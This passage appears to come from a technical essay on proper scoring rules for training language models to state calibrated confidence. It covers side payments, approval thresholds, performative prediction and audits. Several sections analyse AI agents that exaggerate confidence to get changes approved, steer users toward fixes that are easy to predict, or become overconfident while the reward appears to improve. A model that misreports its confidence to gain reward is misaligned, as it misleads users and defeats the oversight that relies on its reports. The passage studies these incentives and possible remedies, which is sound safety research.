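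Even a tiny payment has this effect, because the expected score is flat at its peak. Exaggerating by a small amount d costs d² and earns sd, so some exaggeration always pays. In a preprint, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove this for smooth strictly proper rules in general. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes p, and h(q) the extra payment for stating q. The total expected reward then has the slope

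G″(q)(p − q) + h′(q).

At the honest report, q = p, the first term is zero, which leaves h′(p). Honesty can therefore be optimal for every p only if h′ is zero everywhere, so the extra reward must be the same whatever confidence the model states.

The distortion is roughly h′/G″, where G″ is the curvature of the honest-score curve. This curvature is 2 everywhere for the Brier score. For the log score it is 1/[p(1 − p)], or about 4.8 at p = 0.7, so the same s = 0.2 raises the best report only to about 74%.

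A reader who knew s could undo the Brier distortion by subtracting s/2 from every stated confidence, except at the top of the scale. With s = 0.2, all answers with p above 0.9 get a stated confidence of 100%, so the reader can't tell them apart. Most real side incentives are less regular than this one.

### Approval thresholds

Suppose a coding agent writes a change to a program and states its confidence that the change works. Software applies the change only if the stated confidence is at least 90%. During training, the developer tests every change in isolation and gives the agent the RLCR reward. To encourage finished work, the developer adds a reward of 1 for each applied change that works.

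If a change has a success probability p of 0.6, an honest agent states 60% and the software blocks the change. Stating 90% instead loses 0.3² = 0.09 and gains 0.6 on average. In general, exaggerating raises the agent's expected reward when p is below 0.9 but above (0.9 − p)², which covers every p from about 0.33 to 0.9. The software would then let through some changes that fail two times in three. The agent would state exactly 90% for every change in this range, because stating a higher number would lose more reward and gain nothing extra.

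The agent exaggerates because it gains from a successful change and loses nothing extra when the software applies a bad one. If each failed change that the software applied cost the agent 9, having a change applied would be worth

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

on average. This is negative when p is below 0.9, so the agent would want the software to block exactly the changes that the threshold is meant to block. The side payment has become one of the threshold quizzes used earlier to build the RLCR reward. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states the general principle: the payoff to someone who acts optimally on a forecast is itself a proper scoring rule. A model that shares its user's gains and losses therefore has no reason to mislead the user, but the developer has to know how bad a failure would be.

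*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies an expert who prefers some of the decision maker's options to others, and proposes compensating the expert for what it loses when the decision goes against its preference. For the coding agent, the developer could also give the extra reward for blocked changes that pass their tests. Approval would then not affect the agent's reward, and 60% would again be the best report for a change with p = 0.6. This requires an accurate estimate of what the agent gains from approval. If the compensation is too small, the remaining difference acts as a smaller side payment.

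### Forecasts that decide what gets tested

Even when the score is a model's only reward, misleading forecasts can increase its expected score if the forecasts determine which outcome is observed. Suppose a model forecasts whether each of two bug fixes will work. Fix A has a 0.6 chance of working and fix B has a 0.1 chance. The user applies the fix with the higher stated probability, and the developer uses the Brier reward to score only the forecast for that fix.

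If the model is honest, the user applies A and the model's expected reward is −0.24. If the model states 0% for A and 10% for B, the user applies B and the expected reward is −0.09. The model therefore earns a higher expected reward by steering the user to a fix with a 90% chance of failing, because that fix's outcome is easier to predict. The forecasts do not change either fix's chance of working.

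Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that no scoring rule can make honest forecasts for all the options strictly optimal if the decision maker picks an option deterministically. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, explain that an expert has no incentive to be accurate about an option that nobody will test. They prove that for honesty to be strictly optimal in a market of several forecasters, the decision rule must give every option some chance of being chosen. With a single expert, the rule must do this for almost every forecast. The decision maker must also divide each score by the probability of choosing the option that produced it.

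Suppose the user applies the favoured fix with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If S_A and S_B are the expected scores for the two forecasts, and the model favours A, its expected reward is

0.9 × S_A/0.9 + 0.1 × S_B/0.1 = S_A + S_B.

The total is the same if the model favours B, so the model cannot raise its score by steering the user, and it scores highest when both forecasts are honest. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students have no reason to neglect any question if each has some chance of being graded and those less likely to be graded count for more.

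Sometimes applying the worse fix lowers the user's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.55, or to 0.595 if the user does it only 1% of the time. But at 1% the developer has to multiply the score in those rare cases by 100, so a Brier penalty of 0.81 becomes 81, and such large, infrequent penalties would make training very noisy. The user also has to commit to sometimes applying a fix that probably won't work, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this commitment may not be credible.

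Using several forecasters can reduce the need for randomness. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report without seeing each other's reports. Under certain conditions, their uncertainty about which option will win gives them an incentive to report honestly, even though the decision rule is deterministic. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) scores two or more agents against each other and shows that randomizing among only some of the options is then enough to reward honest forecasts for those options.

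### Asking for a recommendation

The user could instead ask for one recommendation and always follow it. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the expert a share of the profit, so that it earns most by recommending the best option. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) proves that a score that preserves this incentive can also strictly reward an honest forecast of the option's expected utility, meaning its average value to the user, but not of anything else about the outcome.

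They show that any suitable reward amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. Suppose a share pays 1 if the recommended fix works and 0 if it fails, and the model can buy shares at every price t from 0 to 1. Each share is worth p to the model on average, so it should buy at every price below p. If it buys up to a price of q and the outcome is a, its profit is

∫₀^q (a − t) dt = aq − q²/2,

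which is exactly half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore works even when a user always follows the model's recommendation, as long as approval brings the model no other benefit.

For a fix that either works or fails, expected utility is the success probability, so the user loses only the forecasts for the other options. The user loses more when outcomes are complicated. For example, a patient choosing a medicine may want separate probabilities of a cure and of a serious side effect, but a score that strictly rewarded accuracy about each would also give the model a reason to recommend medicines whose effects are easy to predict.

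### The claimed trilemma

Lovén and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to AI agents that need approval to act. They claim that an agent can always do any two of these things, but not all three: choose the most useful action, state its true success probability, and act without human approval. On a task it might fail, the agent can be honest and let the supervisor block it, exaggerate its chances and go ahead, or choose a safer but less useful action.

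The proof assumes that the supervisor does not know the true success probability and decides whether to approve an action based only on the stated confidence. It also assumes that some of the most useful actions have a success probability below the approval threshold. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because the threshold exists to block such actions. The conclusion is less troubling than it sounds, since a supervisor who sets a threshold does not want the agent to act alone on every task.

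The result also requires honesty on every task, which is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and a 75% chance on the other half, and the supervisor's approval threshold is 80%. If the agent states 85% every time, its ECE is zero, but the supervisor approves every task, including the half that should have been blocked.

Exaggeration can also be slow to detect. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of graded answers needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of its size. By their formula, about 600 answers with the same stated confidence are enough to detect an exaggeration of 10 percentage points while keeping false alarms and misses below 5% each. Detecting an exaggeration of 5 points takes about 2,400.

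Their experiment selected among a model's responses without training it. Qwen2.5-7B wrote up to 32 responses to each of 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. A program then added each response's Brier reward, calculated from the true grade, to any bonus for reaching the approval threshold, and chose the response with the highest total. The researchers ran 540 combinations of bonus, threshold, number of responses and random seed. They measured confidence by averaging token probabilities because the model's stated confidence had barely varied in an earlier run, where 93% of the selected responses stated 100% and the rest stated 95%.

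With 32 responses to choose from, raising the bonus from zero to four times the weight of the Brier reward made the average Brier score 41% worse. The selected confidences also bunched just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, on questions that the model normally got right less than 70% of the time, 66% of the selected responses had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. With no bonus, selection halved the Brier score. The researchers found the same pattern with two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B.

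This confirms that the arithmetic applies to real responses, but the program was set to favour responses above the threshold, so it was almost certain to find more of them. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens in training. That may depend on how much the model's reports vary. If the model states 60% and never tries anything near 90%, GRPO has no exaggerated report to reinforce.

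### Raters who prefer confidence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can create an unintended reward for stated confidence, separate from its score. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to get high rewards from the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models give higher rewards to high stated confidence regardless of the answer.

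They added random confidence scores to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using 7 to 10 out of 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. Consistent with this, two language models tested on CommonsenseQA stated a wide range of confidences before preference training and mostly high ones afterwards.

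Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One trained the reward model further, to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other removed the stated confidence c before the reward model scored the answer, then adjusted the score m to

m + 2(m − M)(c − 0.5),

where c runs from 0 to 1 and M is a running average of earlier scores. Both corrections improved calibration compared with ordinary preference training. With the first, Llama 3 8B's ECE on grade-school mathematics fell by 6.4 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

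Neither correction is a proper scoring rule. The second reward is a straight line in c, so the model does best by stating 100% when the answer's expected score is above average and 0% otherwise. The reward −|q − a| has the same flaw. Also, an answer that the reward model scores highly may be wrong.

In 2025, *Rewarding Doubt* and RLCR instead scored stated confidence against checked answers. But a developer who adds such a reward to a preference reward again gives the model extra reward for higher stated confidence. If the reward model's score rises steadily by 0.2 as stated confidence goes from 0% to 100%, then s = 0.2, and the best report is again 10 points too high. Removing the stated confidence before the reward model scores the response would prevent this, although the reward model could still favour assertive wording in the rest.

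### What the remedies cost

Raising the weight of the score reduces exaggeration but does not eliminate it. The table shows what happens to the coding agent if the developer multiplies the RLCR reward and leaves the extra reward for applied changes at 1.

| Weight of the RLCR reward | Success probabilities at which the agent exaggerates to 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
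| 100 | 0.81 to 0.90 |

The extra reward was meant to give the agent an incentive to get its work approved. A weight of 100 has the same effect as cutting that reward to 0.01, so the incentive becomes much weaker. The developer also has to raise both parts of the RLCR reward together, because raising only the Brier part would give the agent a reason to fail hard tasks on purpose.

Committing to a decision rule in advance lets the developer set a threshold that allows for exaggeration, though an agent that knows the threshold can still exaggerate to reach it. With a weight of 100, requiring a stated confidence of about 99.5% would let through only changes with a success probability of at least 0.9. The decisions would be right, but the agent would state the same confidence for every change with a probability between 0.9 and 0.995. With a weight of 1, the incentive to exaggerate is too strong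 for this to work. Even if the software required 100%, the agent would claim it whenever p was above about 0.38. Lovén and colleagues also warn that no single threshold may work if the agent has more to gain from some tasks than from others.

Lovén and colleagues propose a stronger commitment, in which the agent must hand over any task below the threshold to a person or a more capable system. This preserves the value of the work only if the substitute can do it well. The agent would still gain by exaggerating, so the supervisor needs a way to enforce the rule. They assume the supervisor has one but do not provide it.

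The incentive disappears if one model does the work and a second model, rewarded only for accuracy, supplies the confidence that the software compares with the threshold. The separate classifiers that Damani and colleagues tested could fill the second role. However, the developer has to train and run this second model, which has to judge the work about as well as the model that produced it. Small errors in its estimates affect approvals more than they affect its Brier score. If the estimates are typically off by 0.05, its Brier score is only 0.0025 worse, but the software will approve many changes whose success probability is just below the threshold. The incentive could also return if the developer chose between versions of the second model by how much work they let through.

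## When the report changes the belief or outcome it describes

A model rewarded only by its score can still gain from a false report if the report affects what it is scored on. The proof that proper scoring rules reward honesty assumes that the success probability p stays fixed as the stated confidence q changes. This assumption can fail in three ways.

The report may change the outcome, as when a student who hears she will probably pass an exam studies harder. It may change only what the model believes afterwards, because the text a language model writes becomes part of its input. Or training may change the report and the belief together, because both come from the same parameters. A false report can score better than an honest one only if the report changes the outcome. In the other two cases, the same report still scores best, but it is harder to say what an honest report is.

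### A forecast that helps itself come true

Suppose a model tells a student how likely she is to pass, and she works harder the more confident the forecast is. After a report of q, her chance of passing is

f(q) = 0.4 + 0.4q,

so it is 0.4 if the model states 0% and 0.8 if it states 100%. An honest model needs a report that is still true once she has heard it, which is known as a fixed point. Solving q = 0.4 + 0.4q gives q = 2/3.

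The expected Brier score after a report of q is

f(q)(1 − q)² + [1 − f(q)]q² = 0.4 − 0.4q + 0.2q².

| Report | Actual chance of passing | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 0.272 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.222 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.208 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The model scores best by telling the student she is certain to pass, although one in five students told this will fail. The expected Brier score is the squared error, (q − f)², plus f(1 − f), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. When the report had no influence on the outcome, the model could not change the second term. Here, exaggerating adds 0.04 to the squared error but reduces the second term from 0.222 to 0.160.

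Perdomo and colleagues (2020) called forecasting of this kind "performative prediction". Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any value strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response f whose only fixed point is that value, but under which a different report scores better. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point between 0 and 1 is zero.

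The slope of the expected reward shows why. In the notation of the last section, where G(p) is an honest forecaster's expected score, it is

G″(q)[f(q) − q] + f′(q)[S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)].

The first part rewards moving the report towards the true probability. The second is the gain from making success more likely, which works like the side payments in the last section but comes from the scoring rule itself. At a fixed point the first part is zero, so honesty can be optimal only if the report has no influence on the chance of success there or if success and failure earn the same score. Under the Brier score, they earn the same score only when the report is 50%.

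The bias can also go the other way. If people work to prevent the event when the forecast is high, so that f(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q, the honest report is 60%. The best-scoring report is 57.5%, after which the event has a 61% chance of happening.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

For the Brier score, setting the slope to zero gives

q − f(q) = f′(q)(q − ½).

The error is therefore at most half the slope of f. If moving the report from 0% to 100% raised the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, at a steady rate, the best report would be off by at most 5 points. The student's response has a slope of 0.4, so the limit is 20 points, and the best report is off by exactly that much. Oesterheld and colleagues prove general versions of this bound. They also bound the best report's distance from the fixed point when the slope is below 1, and the student example reaches that bound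 too.

The log score's error is at most about 0.22 times the slope, less than half the limit for the Brier score. With the log score, the best report to the student is 82%, and her actual chance is then 73%.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with 948 randomly generated responses to the forecast. The distance between the best report and the true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10. This shows that substantial errors are common when influence is random and often strong. The simulation doesn't measure how strongly real people respond to a model's stated confidence, which we would need to know to estimate the bias in use.

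Some forecasts have several fixed points, and then even honesty leaves a choice. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after a forecast of q is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. The honest 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, although one leaves the bank fairly safe and the other probably ruins it. If the model can choose any report, it does best by announcing a run with certainty. That makes a run 95% likely and brings the expected score down to 0.054, while the best it can do with a low forecast is about 0.078.

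### Scoring rules that limit the incentive

For forecasts with two outcomes, a developer can shrink the error by changing the rule. Under any smooth rule, the best report is off by

f′(q) · [S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)] / G″(q).

G″ is the rate at which the difference in square brackets grows with q, so the error is small if the difference grows quickly relative to its size. For example, if the difference is the exponential function S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) = e^(Kq), the error is f′(q)/K. With K = 40, the best report to the student is 68.3%, and her actual chance is 67.3%.

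The drawback is that the rule penalizes errors very unevenly. It penalizes a small misreport nearly 800 times as much near two thirds as it does a misreport of the same size near one half, because e^(40/6) is about 790. A model trained with this rule might learn to forecast well near the top of the scale and badly everywhere else. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has this flaw, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The exponential rule also rewards higher fixed points more, so in the bank example it would favour a forecast close to 90%.

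With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. A forecast of two outcomes can only move up or down, and a steep enough rule heavily penalizes either move. A forecast of three can also move to a different report that would score the same if it were honest, and the outcome probabilities may change in response in a way that raises the score. But the proof guarantees only a small error, about 0.013 times the strength of the response when the response is weak, so it does not show that errors in practice must be large. The theorem also does not apply to a confidence in a single answer, which is either right or wrong, though it would apply to probabilities spread over several diagnoses.

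### Audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asks whether penalties for misreporting can restore honesty. In one of his models, the true probability starts at p₀ and drifts a fraction α of the way towards the report. The student is an example, with p₀ = 2/3 and α = 0.4. Suppose an expert who reports q also expects to lose (k/2)(q − p₀)² from audits, where k measures how strict they are. Under the Brier score, the best report is then

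p₀ + α(2p₀ − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α),

or 100% if this is larger than 1. For the student it is 100% with no audits, 72.2% with k = 2 and 67.9% with k = 10. Stricter audits bring the report closer to two thirds but never all the way, because the penalty for a tiny exaggeration is close to zero.

Chan suggests paying the expert a fixed amount for any forecast and relying on audits alone, which makes p₀ the best report. He acknowledges that the penalty assumes p₀ is known, and that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm. In training, subtracting a penalty from the reward would be easy, but finding p₀ would be hard, since a developer who already knew it would not need the forecast.

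His standard of honesty also differs from a fixed point, because he wants the expert to report the probability as it was before anyone reacted. Both lead to the same report for the student, but not in his other model, where extreme forecasts pull the true probability towards one half. (An election forecast might do this if the favourite's supporters then stay at home.) If p₀ is 0.9, a report of 90% meets his standard, but the event then happens only 64% of the time. After a report of 78%, the event happens 78% of the time, so someone deciding how to act after the forecast needs that number.

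### Conditional forecasts and repeated outcomes

Sometimes no report is true once people have heard it. Boeken and colleagues give the example of forecasting Covid-19 cases. In a simplified version, the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds 50%. Many cases are certain without distancing, and distancing prevents them. A forecast above 50% is therefore false because it leads the government to prevent the cases, and a forecast of 50% or lower is false because the government doesn't act and many cases occur.

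The forecaster can avoid this problem by making one forecast for each policy, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. Both stay true whatever the government does after reading them, because the forecast affects the cases only through the policy. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. A forecast for the student would be conditional on hours of study, such as "60% if you study for ten hours, 75% if you study for twenty."

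Even when a correct forecast exists, another forecast may score better. Ordinary proper rules still reward the forecaster for steering the decision towards outcomes that are easy to predict, as with the two bug fixes in the last section. One of the paper's remedies applies when the forecaster's reward is the decision maker's own payoff. If the best option is known to beat all others by more than some margin, the developer can add a strictly proper score for the chosen option, scaled to stay within that margin. The added score rewards an honest forecast for that option and is too small to change which option is best.

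The other remedy removes the unpredictability from the score and keeps only the squared error, (q − f)². Nobody can observe f, but several outcomes that follow the same report are enough to estimate the squared error without bias. With two independent outcomes, a₁ and a₂, the estimator in Boeken and colleagues simplifies to

(a₁ − q)(a₂ − q).

Each factor averages f − q, so the product averages (f − q)². Suppose the model gives two similar students the same forecast. If it states 100%, the product is 1 when both fail and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.2² = 0.04. At the honest 67% the average is zero, so making the students more predictable brings no benefit. Single estimates are noisy and can be negative, which does not affect the incentive but would slow learning. The method also needs at least two outcomes for every report, and a user with one decision provides only one outcome.

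### What training would find

Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish the best-scoring report from a stable one. A report is stable if, given the probabilities it brings about, no other report would have scored better. Promising the student a pass is not stable, because her chance of passing is then 80% and a report of 80% would have scored better. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

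Repeated retraining can lead to a stable report without a special scoring rule. Suppose a model starts by telling every student 40%, and the developer keeps retraining it to match the latest results. It will state 56%, then 62.4%, then 65%, and approach 66.7%. The reports converge whenever f has a slope between −1 and 1, as long as the developer treats each batch of results as given.

Within a single training run, the algorithm determines where the report ends up. A direct loss adjusts the report to fit the observed outcome. With the Brier score, it moves the report in proportion to 2[f(q) − q] on average, so the report settles at the fixed point. A policy gradient method follows the whole expected reward, including the report's effect on the outcome. For the student, the slope of that reward is 0.4 − 0.4q, which is positive for every q below 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore expect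 direct losses to lead to fixed points and policy gradients to lead to the best-scoring report. The title of Treutlein and Hudson's *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* refers to an instruction that makes software treat a quantity as a constant when it computes a gradient, which is how a direct loss treats the outcome.

GRPO is a policy gradient method, but its group average complicates the prediction. Suppose half the forecasts in a group are 60% and half are 80%. The table uses the Brier reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

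| How the developer obtains outcomes | Advantage of 60% | Advantage of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecast goes to a different student, and her result scores it | −0.012 | +0.012 |
| One forecast, picked at random, goes to a student, and her result scores them all | +0.004 | −0.004 |

With separate students, the exaggerated forecast earns more because it improves its own student's chances. When all the forecasts share one result, they all benefit equally if that result becomes easier to predict, and subtracting the group average removes this benefit. The remaining reward favours forecasts close to the average chance of passing, 68%, so training moves towards the fixed point. This is an inference from GRPO's formula, which Oesterheld and colleagues do not discuss, and it needs to be tested experimentally.

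Neither arrangement rewards influence if the questions were about events settled before training began. But choosing between finished models can still reward it. If a developer releases two versions and keeps the one with the better Brier score among real students, the version that always predicts a pass with certainty wins, scoring 0.200 against the honest version's 0.222 (lower is better). Oesterheld and colleagues make a similar point about automated searches over training methods.

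### Confidence before the answer

In most of the training methods described earlier, the model answers before it states its confidence, so f is flat and the ordinary proof applies. If the model states its confidence first, it reads that confidence while working out the answer, which may affect how carefully it reasons or which answer it picks.

Suppose the effect has the same form as before, so an answer that follows a stated confidence of q is right with probability 0.4 + 0.4q. The expected RLCR reward, which was 2pq − q² for a fixed p, becomes

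2q(0.4 + 0.4q) − q² = 0.8q − 0.2q².

The expected reward keeps rising up to q = 1, where it is 0.6, compared with 0.44 at the fixed point. Each response in a GRPO group has its own answer and its own grade, as in the first row of the table, so we should expect training to push the model towards always stating 100%. Its accuracy would also rise, from 67% to 80%. A developer who watched only the reward and the accuracy would see steady improvement while the model became 20 points overconfident.

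This example is hypothetical, and the effect of a written confidence on a later answer could be weak or even negative. Stating the answer before the confidence prevents this effect and has no downside. The effect is harder to avoid with agents that state a confidence at every step of a task, because each number becomes part of the text that guides later steps. An agent might stop checking its work after writing "95% likely to succeed" at step 3, or give up after writing "5%".

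When the model has to state its confidence before answering, a developer could adapt the method of repeated outcomes. The model would write its confidence once and then produce two separate answers, and the reward for the confidence would be −(a₁ − q)(a₂ − q). The reward for correctness would have to apply only to the answer tokens. Otherwise the model would again gain by writing whatever number led to better answers. This is also an inference from the theory.

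### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about belief itself. According to accuracy-first epistemology, a person's degrees of belief should be as close to the truth as possible, and its proponents often measure closeness with rules like the Brier score. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) discusses a challenge to this view that Hilary Greaves published in 2013.

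In her example, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she has a degree of belief x that the first child is there, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x. Suppose Emily is otherwise honest about the ten. Her expected total Brier score over all eleven beliefs is

(1 − x)² + 10(1 − 0.5x)(0.5x).

If she believes that the child she sees is there, x is 1 and the total is 2.5, because each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she convinces herself that the child is not there, the total is only 1, because all ten are certain to come out. Greaves argues that an accuracy-first theory implies that this self-deception is rational, although it seems plainly irrational. Joyce and Weatherson note that this is the only one of her five cases that is a problem for every form of consequentialism she considers.

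Michael Caie, also in 2013, used a self-referential claim to challenge the rule that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The claim is true exactly when your degree of belief in it is below one half. Like the Covid-19 forecast, it has no fixed point. If you believe it to degree 0.5, it is false, so the most accurate degree of belief in its denial is 1. These two beliefs add up to 1.5, although the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. Yet their total Brier score is 0.25, which is better than the 0.5 scored by the best pair that obeys the laws, 0.5 and 0.5.

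Konek and Levinstein reply that we should judge a state of belief by different standards from the act of adopting it. An act is good if it brings about what we want, while a belief is good if it fits the world as it is. In an example they borrow from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If he takes margarine when the list says butter, he has bought the wrong thing. If he takes margarine and the detective writes butter, her record is wrong, and swapping the goods in his basket would not correct her mistake. On their view, deceiving herself is the best act for Emily if accuracy is all she wants, but the resulting state of belief is irrational because, once in it, she would know that a more accurate state was available, one that also included belief in the first child.

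That test checks whether another belief would fit the world better if the world stayed fixed, so it is in effect the test for a stable report. In a related analysis by Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent that treats its report as evidence about the outcome chooses the best-scoring report, while one that counts only some causal effects can end up at a fixed point.

The dispute is about whether the test is justified. Arguments that accuracy requires coherent beliefs usually compare beliefs while holding the truth fixed, whereas ordinary decision theory considers the effects of a choice. Someone who cares only about accuracy might fairly ask why they should ignore a way to increase it. Konek and Levinstein answer by appealing to what beliefs are for.

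Their answer does not easily apply to a model's stated confidence, because stating a number is an act, and reinforcement learning selects acts by their reward. A model trained with a policy gradient on the sum of Emily's eleven scores would learn to deny that the child was there. If the developer wants a record like the detective's, the training method has to hold the outcome fixed, since the score alone does not.

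### When only the model's belief changes

A model that has just written "confidence: 90%" may give a similar figure if asked again, simply because the first number is in front of it. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right 60% of the time, and that the model's later estimate moves four fifths of the way from 60% towards whatever number it has written:

later estimate = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8q.

After writing 90%, the model estimates 84%. The report is 6 points from this later belief but 30 points from the truth. If the estimate moved all the way to the report, every report would match the later belief and so be a fixed point.

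The stated confidence doesn't change whether the answer is right, so the Brier reward is unaffected. The expected reward still peaks at 60%, and training works as before. However, the test of honesty fails. Oesterheld and colleagues define an honest report as one that matches the expert's belief after the report is made. This is reasonable for the knowledgeable expert they have in mind, whose beliefs change only because the outcome probabilities do, but a language model's estimate can also change because the text suggests a number.

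An evaluator should therefore not treat a model's agreement with its own earlier statement as evidence that the statement was sincere. The evaluator can instead show the question and answer, without the stated confidence, to a fresh copy of the model and compare the copy's estimate with the original number, or estimate the model's confidence from its internal activations before it writes the number. The evaluator can still check stated confidences against graded answers, but this measures accuracy and cannot distinguish an honest mistake from a false report.

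### Training without an earlier belief

The theory of scoring rules originally assumed that forecasters already held a belief, and that payment gave them a reason to reveal it without changing it. A training reward changes the parameters that produce the model's answers, its stated confidence and any internal estimate behind that confidence, so there is no belief independent of the reward for it to elicit.

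Suppose a model states 95% for a certain kind of question before training and 60% afterwards, and is right 60% of the time after training. It may have had a good estimate all along and learned to report it, or it may have learned to make the estimate during training. It may also have learned to give 60% for questions with certain features, without having anything that deserves to be called a belief. The reward is the same in all three cases. Oesterheld and colleagues state that they assume an AI model has beliefs for its reports to match.

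Used this way, a proper scoring rule is an estimation method that fits the model's stated confidence to the grades of answers that look alike to the model. Those grades can shift as the answers change during training, so the current model has to keep producing new answers for the rule to score.

Calibration is still well defined under this reading, and it is just as useful to a user who only wants to know how often such answers are right. But good calibration does not establish that the model is honest, because honesty requires a belief for the report to match. Evidence of such a belief would have to come from outside the score. The Qwen3-14B experiment described earlier provides a little, because a probe could estimate correctness from the model's activations before the model had learned to state those estimates. However, the researchers trained the probe on graded answers, so its success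 shows only that the information was present in the activations.
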